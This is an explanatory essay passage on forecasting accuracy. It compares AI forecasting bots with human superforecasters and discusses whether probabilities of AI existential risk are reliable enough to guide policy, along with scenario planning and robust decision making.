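The organisers designed the training to reduce biases, such as ignoring how often similar events happen, but it worked almost entirely by making people's answers less erratic. The bias estimate in the last row is uncertain, with only a 73% chance that superforecasters were less biased than ordinary trained teams. "Noise" here covers any variation that the model can't link to the outcome, so it may include patterns the model doesn't capture.

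Superforecasters scored 0.60 for information, while untrained individuals scored 0.32. Putting the estimates for both groups back into the model, with a fifth of events happening, gives a rough idea of each group's ceiling.

| | Expected Brier score | With the same information but no bias or noise |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained individuals | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| Superforecasters | 0.13 | 0.10 |

An untrained person who got rid of all bias and noise would do about as well as a superforecaster. A superforecaster who did the same would improve by less than a quarter, because most of the remaining error comes from missing information. The real scores, 0.19 and 0.08, were lower than the model's, so the comparison is more useful than the exact figures.

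All the forecasters could read the same news. The superforecasters raised the ceiling set by what an untrained person had noticed, but they only came closer to the existing ceiling set by all public information.

Combining forecasts also helps mainly by reducing noise. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues found in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* that simple averaging helps almost entirely by reducing noise, while prediction markets and more complex statistical methods also reduce bias and extract more information. Suppose an event starts with even odds, and two forecasters with independent pieces of evidence each say 70%. Their average is 70%, but someone with both pieces of evidence should multiply the odds (7/3 × 7/3) and say 84%.

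### AI forecasters catch up

Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots, chosen by their results on other questions. For a yes-or-no question, the bots' score against the professionals is

100 × ln(b/h),

where b and h are the probabilities that the bots and the humans gave to what actually happened. If the humans gave 61% to an outcome and the bots gave 50%, the humans lead by 20 points. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the average lead per question since the comparisons began.

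| Period | Professionals' lead |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | 11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | 8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | 17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | 20.0 |
| January–April 2026 | 1.25 |
| May–August 2026 | 0.26 |

The latest result is a statistical tie between the bot team and the professionals. Its p-value of 0.935 implies a standard error of about three points, so a true lead of as much as six points for either side is plausible. The four best individual forecasters were all human, although bots took four of the top ten places, up from one in the spring. Adding more bots made the team worse. A team of all 274 trailed the professionals by 12 points, since a median or an average can't remove errors that most members share.

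Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* reports that the professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it, while the bots had an hour and a half. The questions covered only the next few months, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter.

Bots have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, an open contest. They held five of the top ten places in August 2026, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), and finished first and second in September, according to *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (AFP, 2026). De Neufville, who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, says such contests are closer to exhibitions than strict head-to-head tests.

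The other main comparison is ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. In October 2025 the language model GPT-4.5 had a Brier score of 0.101 on it, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters, according to *AI Forecasting in 2026*. The institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that by July 2026 several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, ranked above them on questions taken from prediction platforms. However, the superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, on different questions, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for the autumn.

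### Does a tie mean a ceiling?

If people and AI systems forecast in different ways but are equally accurate, perhaps neither can get much more accurate, though the tie could have other explanations. AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* associates a similar view, that forecasting has "irreducible error", with the "AI as Normal Technology" school of thought.

One possibility is that the bots are still improving and will overtake the professionals, whose performance is flat. A comparison made as the bots drew level would then look like convergence. The two groups have been close in only two seasons, and the change between those seasons was too small to distinguish a stall from slow progress. If the bots stay level with the professionals for several more years while the models behind them improve, the case for a ceiling will be much stronger.

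Some evidence suggests that bots can still improve. In spring 2026 Metaculus ran eight pairs of simple bots. The two bots in each pair used the same model with different amounts of reasoning, and the one that reasoned more did better every time. For GPT-5.1, the average score was 11.3 with high reasoning and 4.6 without it. Bots at a ceiling would gain nothing from more reasoning. The best of these simple bots came only 18th, though, so the leaders may have less to gain. De Neufville points out that bots still can't read some web pages that people can, which developers should be able to fix.

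People and bots may also tie because both are missing the same information, which may be why teams in the Fragile Families Challenge tied. Researchers could test this by giving both documents that neither could otherwise see, such as a company's internal schedule. A large improvement in their forecasts would show that missing information had limited them.

Copying would also produce a tie. Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots, which rules out direct copying there, but both sides could still consult prediction markets. ForecastBench gives forecasters the market price, and superforecasters had it too. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* notes that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in how they compare with AI.

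In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated the score a forecaster would get on ForecastBench by repeating the market price. On the benchmark's index, a perfect forecaster scores 100 and one who always answers 50% scores 50.

| Forecaster, on market questions | Index |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own models without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone repeating the price | 70.9 |
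| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's best system | 76.6 |

Most of the skill in the benchmark's own models came from the market price, and they would have done better by repeating it unchanged. Of 527 entries, 442 were significantly worse than the price, and none was clearly better after Dominus corrected for running so many tests. Only Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters came close. Others had singled out those two in advance, so it's reasonable to test them without the correction, and both then beat the price. Copying the price therefore can't be the whole reason the two were level. Running the leading bots with and without access to market prices would show how much the bots depend on those prices.

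Easy questions can also hide differences in skill. About half of ForecastBench's market questions had a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%. If an event's true chance is 3%, a perfect forecaster expects a Brier score of 0.0291, and one who says 6%, twice the true chance, expects 0.0300. Telling the two apart takes an enormous number of such questions. Good Judgment would prefer questions from people with real decisions to make, over a range of time horizons. A tie on easy questions that disappeared on harder ones would not be evidence of a ceiling.

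Some forecasters also seem to beat the markets. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports average Brier scores of 0.086 for its forecasters and 0.101 for the prediction market Polymarket on 16 races, assuming that the Democrat won the undecided race in Alaska. The races aren't independent, because a national swing affects them all. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) mentions a founder whose AI supposedly turned $35 into $2 million on another market in seven months, but founders whose AI lost money are less likely to report their results.

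Market prices and crowd forecasts also have correctable errors. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million questions on four platforms. The forecasts generally matched how often events happened but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

The most direct test needs no new forecasts. If two forecasters give probabilities a and b, the average of their Brier scores is always higher than the Brier score of their average forecast, by

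(a − b)²/4.

Suppose the professionals and the bots have equal Brier scores but typically differ by 20 percentage points. Averaging their forecasts would then lower the score by 0.01, so neither team had reached the ceiling for the information they have between them. If they agreed on nearly every question, they might have reached a ceiling, but they might also have used the same sources or copied each other. Equal scores alone therefore can't show whether they have reached a ceiling. Metaculus could measure how much they disagree using forecasts it already has.

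### What more computing power could add

More computing power can't supply some of the information forecasters lack. There are no past cases of AI replacing the best AI researchers for them to learn from. A company's secret release plan may leave traces in job advertisements or building permits, but a company that wants to surprise its rivals can leave misleading ones. And no database contains plans for an export ban that no government has thought of yet.

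More computing power can, however, allow much more research into public information. De Neufville estimates that an AI system does in half an hour what would take him a week. Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travels for another. Few people would do this for a single forecast. In the tournament model's terms, such research increases information as well as reducing noise.

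Bots can also update their forecasts constantly, and fresh information is valuable. Dominus found that market prices had a Brier score of 0.077, compared with 0.084 for prices on the same questions ten days earlier, so ten days of news removed about 9% of the error. But faster updating helps most with questions that are nearly settled and does little for forecasts needed years in advance.

A bot can also make many forecasts at once, including one for each of the 1,024 combinations of ten policies mentioned earlier, though nobody could score most of them. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier and found them significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts there expected gradual improvement but thought the systems were still behind the best superforecasters.

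The institute is using Freeciv, a computer strategy game, to study such forecasts. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes, much as Music Lab ran the same market eight times. This will show whether AI systems can predict the effects of a decision in a world with fixed rules, but not whether they know the rules that govern AI companies and governments.

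Simulations of the real world have the same weakness. Running a model of the AI industry 10,000 times gives the model's own probability of an event to within about one percentage point. If the model's assumptions put that probability 20 points too high, a million more runs will make the estimate more precise but leave it about 20 points too high.

### Can AI systems forecast AI?

AI systems now match the best people on ordinary questions, but they seem to share the human tendency to underestimate AI. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026 top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year. If OpenAI's September solution counts, that forecast has a Brier score of 0.90, far worse than the 0.25 a 50% forecast would have scored. One miss is weak evidence, but Alexander writes that both groups have underestimated AI progress every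 year, and the models in the CUSP study also expected advances later than they came. He notes that some experts don't think AI questions are a special problem.

The shared error fits the idea that people and bots rely on the same information, and perhaps on the same habits. Metaculus reminds its own bots in their prompt that good forecasters "put extra weight on the status quo". That is sensible advice for most subjects, and 67% of the yes-or-no questions in its spring tournament ended in "no". But it could be bad advice for benchmarks where scores go from nearly zero to nearly perfect within a year. Metaculus could test this by running the same bots on AI questions with and without that sentence.

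## What can forecasts say about rare and unprecedented events?

A forecaster who always bets on the status quo can look good for decades before a rare event proves them wrong. Nuño Sempere, a member of the Samotsvety forecasting group, gives an example in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*. Suppose a worldwide catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening each year, and one forecaster always says 2% while another always says 0%. There is a 67% chance that the first 20 years pass without a catastrophe, which would leave the forecaster who said 0% with the better record. Even if a catastrophe happens in the fiftieth year, their Brier scores barely differ, because the squared errors add up to 1.00 for the forecaster who said 0% and 0.98 for the one who said 2%.

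The public makes the comparison harder by looking at forecasts mainly after extreme events, as it did after the 2008 financial crisis. Someone who predicts a crash every year will seem like a good forecaster when one happens. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) calls this problem the forecaster's dilemma.

### Three hundred quiet trials

Suppose engineers say that a type of rocket has a 1% chance of exploding at each launch. If they are right, the chance of n launches in a row without an explosion is 0.99ⁿ. It takes 299 comparable launches without an explosion for this to fall below 5%, the usual standard for rejecting a claim. Rejecting a 0.1% chance takes about 3,000 such launches, and rejecting a one-in-a-million chance takes about 3 million.

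There are no comparable trials for estimating the probability of a catastrophe that AI has never caused. Past years without one are weak evidence about the risk, because the systems people worry about didn't exist in most of them. Even the outcome may do little to show which forecast was better. Suppose one forecaster gives a 1% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 and another gives 0.01%. If humanity survives, the evidence favours the lower forecast by a factor of only 0.9999/0.99, or about 1.01. Extinction from AI would favour the higher forecast by a factor of 100, but no one would be alive to use that evidence.

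This limits how well anyone can check a forecast, which is different from a ceiling on accuracy. One of the two numbers may be excellent, but readers have no track record they can use to identify it.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's case against the numbers

Arvind Narayanan, one of the teachers of the Princeton course on limits to prediction, and Sayash Kapoor think governments should not rely on such numbers at all. They explain why in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), an essay on their site AI as Normal Technology. They don't object to research that forecasts existential risks, which are dangers to humanity's survival or long-term future. But they argue that a state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so a government that acts on a probability must be able to explain where it came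 from. They see three ways to justify a probability.

An inductive estimate comes from past cases. Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, and the estimate might vary by 20% depending on which drivers they pick. For extinction from AI, people have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as comparable cases. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these is evidence of whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

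A deductive estimate comes from a trusted model of how something works. Scientists have never seen an asteroid cause a global catastrophe, but they have recorded thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from these to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. Forecasters have no comparable physical model for AI. Some models assume that human-level AI will need about as much computation as the brain, but this assumption is shaky and doesn't help estimate the risk of losing control of AI.

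That leaves subjective estimates, which rest on the forecaster's judgement. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament produced these estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100.

| | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to 0 | 0.38% | 1% |

The forecasts of a fairly worried expert and a fairly relaxed superforecaster still differed by a factor of at least 100 after participants had spent months trying to persuade each other. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' explanations and found mostly speculation, with little use of quantitative models.

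They also list reasons why the estimates may be too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to study it, and those worried about existential risk are more likely to take up forecasting. They add that the logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who says 0% before the event happens, so an uncertain forecaster should choose the higher end of their range. This is only partly right. Someone who thinks 1% and 0.01% equally plausible does best by reporting the average, 0.505%. That is close to the higher figure on a logarithmic scale, but it isn't inflated, because it is the probability implied by their uncertainty.

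### Could we detect inflated estimates?

Narayanan and Kapoor go further and argue that no track record can reveal a forecaster who exaggerates small risks. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who know the true probability of every event they forecast. F always reports the true probability. G does too, unless it is below 1%, in which case G reports 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, F would need about 100 million forecasts to have a 95% chance of outscoring G under the logarithmic score, and about a trillion under the Brier score.

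These figures are so large because F and G forecast different events, and luck in the events outweighs the tiny difference in skill. If both answered the same questions, their scores would differ only when an event's true chance was below 1%. About 100,000 shared questions would then be enough under either score, or about 1,000 if every event had a true chance below 1%.

Researchers can now run something close to that tournament in simulated worlds. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) paused a city-building game and replayed it 1,000 times from the same moment with different random numbers. The share of replays in which an event occurred gave its true chance, to within about 0.3 percentage points for a 1% event, so they could score forecasts against that chance without waiting for enough rare events to occur. Across 940 questions about events with a chance of 5% or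 less, the average chance was 1.5%, while the average forecasts of 24 AI models ranged from 5% to 30%. More capable models overestimated these chances by less.

Part of this gap comes from how the researchers selected the questions. A sensible forecaster who can't tell a 1% event from a 10% one will answer somewhere in between, and those answers will look too high on any set of questions chosen because the true chance was low. In the same project, the models also made some forecasts that were too low. When they forecast quantities 150 turns ahead in Freeciv, the outcome exceeded their 75th percentile 56% of the time, when it should have been at most 25%. They made the same mistake with historical American measles data. A forecaster can overestimate the chance of rare events and still underestimate how much things will grow, so we can't assume that estimates of AI risk err only upwards.

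Some rare harms from AI can also be forecast in the way scientists forecast asteroid impacts. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) measures how likely various queries are to draw a harmful answer from a model, then extrapolates to queries riskier than any tested. Its average error on a logarithmic scale was about 0.8, compared with 3.3 to 4.0 for a method that assumed a different shape for the tail of the distribution. The approach works when the rare event is a more extreme version of something common and the extrapolation gets the tail's shape right. Human extinction doesn't meet the first condition, because there is no record of smaller cases to extrapolate from.

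### Decisions imply probabilities

The most basic reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that policy decisions imply a probability even when nobody states one. Suppose a safety programme costs $1 billion and would halve the expected loss from a disaster that would otherwise cost $1 trillion. On average, the programme pays for itself if the chance of the disaster is above 0.2%. A government that rejects it as too expensive is acting as though the chance is lower, and stating that estimate would at least let other people challenge it.

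Alexander defends such numbers in Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. He argues that a probability describes the balance between outcomes, not how much evidence lies behind it. A fair coin and a coin with an unknown bias both have a 50% chance of landing heads. If an expert says that a Mars landing by 2050 is "unlikely", a space agency still has to ask whether that means 5% or 25%, because it might plan differently in each case. Narayanan and Kapoor say they largely agree, but they object that the estimates for AI are unreliable and lack a justification that a government could give to the public.

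The reply about implied probabilities doesn't fully answer that complaint, since even an unavoidable number can be a poor reason to restrict what people do. But the critics' own advice needs justifying too. They write that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk. Aryeh Englander, commenting on the essay, asked how they could be confident of that if nobody can estimate the risk. They recommend policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and Englander added that the policies should also help if it is high.

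The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell argues in *x-risk agnosticism* that not knowing which estimate to trust is a reason for concern. Someone unsure whether to rely on human history, experts or the arguments themselves should give each some weight, and some of these approaches imply a high risk. Chappell estimates a 0.1% to 5% chance of a global existential catastrophe this century, but concedes that these are "basically made-up numbers". People pay for safety engineers at nuclear reactors that are very unlikely to fail, and Chappell thinks dismissing existential risk altogether would require extreme confidence that no catastrophe will happen, perhaps putting the chance below one in a million.

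This argument moves the difficulty to the weights given to each model, which are no easier to check than the original probability. Suppose someone gives 90% weight to a model in which the risk is 0.01% and 10% weight to one in which it is 10%. The combined risk is about 1%, and nearly all of it comes from the higher-risk model. If that model's weight falls to 1%, the combined risk falls to about 0.1%. Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025) calls a version of this reasoning the "nontrivial probability gambit", because a 1% credence in enormous stakes is enough to make the expected stakes enormous. Narayanan and Kapoor raise a similar worry and draw a comparison to Pascal's wager, in which a tiny chance of an infinite reward outweighs everything else.

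### Does short-run accuracy help?

Nobody can score forecasts for 2100, so the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether accuracy on the tournament's 38 answered questions could indicate whose forecasts to trust. The correlations between participants' accuracy and their views on various risks by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate quarter of participants did not hold a distinctive view.

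So we can't tell from the track records which side to believe. The study leaves open whether skill helps over long periods, because it compared accuracy with opinions about 2100, and nobody knows whether those opinions are correct. The test was also weak. With at most 169 participants, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.15 to be statistically significant. Scores on 38 questions, some of them closely linked, also measure skill imprecisely, which pulls any correlation towards zero. Even a strong correlation could have been misleading. A few years of unexpectedly fast progress would raise the scores of people who expect a lot from AI, and those people may also be more worried about it for reasons the short-run questions didn't test.

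Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. The researchers suspect that people look harder for evidence that supports their own side when they don't expect to be proved wrong soon. Alternatively, the more and less worried participants may hold theories whose predictions are the same for the next few years but differ later. In that case, no short-run question could distinguish between the theories, however well the participants reasoned. Three months before the tournament began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, warned that tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk because feedback is slow and good short-run proxies are hard to find.

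### Practical obstacles

Besides slow feedback, Sempere lists several difficulties, most of which apply to any long-range question about AI:

- Habits that work over months, such as favouring the status quo, may fail over decades.
- The answer depends on which good forecasters the organisers pick. Samotsvety expected more dramatic change from AI than the tournament's superforecasters did.
- Key concepts are vague. Sempere's colleague Misha Yagudin knows of at least five definitions of human-level AI. Even the price of computing power is ambiguous when a chipmaker invests in a company that spends the money on its chips.
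- Some answers come too late to use or reward. A cash prize for predicting unimaginable wealth would be worth little to the winner.
- Few questions bear on a decision. One contest asked how many papers on language processing would appear online by 2030.
- Most forecasters are badly paid hobbyists who spend little time on each question, and scoring rules can discourage them from sharing what they know.
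- Updating probabilities as evidence arrives works only if the truth is among the possibilities considered. Sempere suspects that for AI it often isn't, and notes that observers generally failed to foresee the rise of language models.

Money and effort could fix the vague definitions, the hobbyists' pay and the gap between forecasting questions and decisions. Forecasts about 2100 would still take just as long to check, and money and effort can only partly help with possibilities that nobody has thought of. Sempere still thinks forecasting does reasonably well compared with other ways people try to understand AI's future, such as books and online arguments.

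*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, found similar problems in forecasts of artificial general intelligence. The researchers used language models to write most of the text and checked it themselves. They note that no forecast of general AI's arrival had been scored, because it had not arrived, and that a good record of predicting next year's benchmark results may not carry over to predicting that arrival. They also cite an analysis of 95 older predictions in which experts' dates were indistinguishable from those of non-experts.

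The review rates trends in computing power, investment and the general shift towards earlier dates as highly robust signals. It rates scaling laws as medium, and specific dates and economic forecasts as low. The ratings reflect how consistent and independent the signals are, not how accurate they have been. The shift towards earlier dates may deserve a lower rating. Surveys, prediction markets and models all moved in the same direction, but the people behind them read the same news and often each other's forecasts. The dates still depend heavily on the wording of the question, as they did in Grace's 2016 survey. In the later survey that RAND cites, the medians for the two wordings were 2047 and 2116.

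### Acting on rough forecasts

A planner may not need a precise probability. If experts' estimates run from 0.1% to 5% and a measure is worth its cost at any probability above 0.05%, they can agree on the measure without settling their dispute. A range doesn't settle the decision when the break-even point lies inside it, as the 0.2% in the earlier example does. The ends of the range are also guesses, and a cautious planner can set them so far apart that the range includes every break-even point.

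Scenario planning avoids probabilities. Sarma and colleagues recommend treating general AI as defence planners treat a war over Taiwan, which they prepare for without agreeing on how likely it is. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) proposes that governments write a broad set of AI scenarios and work out what they would need in each, as the American emergency agency FEMA has done for other disasters. Meeting all these needs would cost far more than any realistic budget, so governments would still have to choose which to fund. Sempere worries that scenario planners may assume even more than forecasters do about how events will unfold, and have no way to notice that all their scenarios are wrong.

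Early-warning indicators let a planner wait for evidence before taking expensive steps. The RAND review suggests reassessing plans if AI systems complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own, or if they automate more than half of AI research. It also warns against automatic trip wires, because AI has already passed several supposedly dramatic thresholds without much change in policy, and people argue about what each one means when it is reached. Indicators of rare dangers also give mostly false alarms. If 1% of years are dangerous, and an indicator sounds in 90% of dangerous years and 10% of safe ones, the chance of danger when it sounds is only about 8%. Annual reviews can also be too slow, because a capability that doubles every four months grows eightfold in a year.

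Robust decision making combines these ideas. Planners look for a policy that does acceptably in many possible futures, rather than the best policy for the most likely one. They simulate a candidate policy in many futures, find the conditions in which it fails, change it and try again. Planners have used related methods for water supplies and climate policy. *Generative AI-assisted Participatory Modeling in Socio-Environmental Planning under Deep Uncertainty* (2026) cites a 2003 book on these methods by Robert Lempert and colleagues.

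The table extends the safety programme example to three policies and three futures. The figures are invented costs in billions of dollars. In the last column, strict limits fail because developers move to other countries.

| Policy | AI proves safe | AI is dangerous and limits work | AI is dangerous and limits fail | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on as now | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 900 |
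| Build testing and emergency capacity | 1 | 501 | 501 | 401 |
| Impose strict limits now | 100 | 100 | 1,100 | 599 |

A policy's regret in a given future is how much more it costs than the best policy for that future. Building capacity has the smallest worst-case regret, although it is the best policy in only one of the three futures. It also has the lowest average cost whenever the chance of danger is between 0.2% and about 20%, however likely the limits are to fail. If the tournament's participants had been forecasting this disaster, the median superforecaster, at 0.38%, and the median expert, at 3%, should both have chosen to build capacity, without needing to settle their disagreement about the probability.

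But the agreement depends on the costs in the table. If extra capacity prevented 1% of the loss instead of half, it would be better than carrying on only if the chance of danger were above 10%, and both medians are too low for that. Sarma and colleagues note that the harm from excessive caution is easy to overlook because nobody can count the innovations that people never pursued. They also note that under the shortest forecasts, much of the preparation would not be ready in time.

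The choice of futures matters as much as the costs. If the planner had not considered that limits might fail, the table would lack its last column, and strict limits would have the smallest worst-case regret, at 100. Simulating thousands of futures makes such an omission less likely, but none of them will include a kind of disaster that nobody has imagined.
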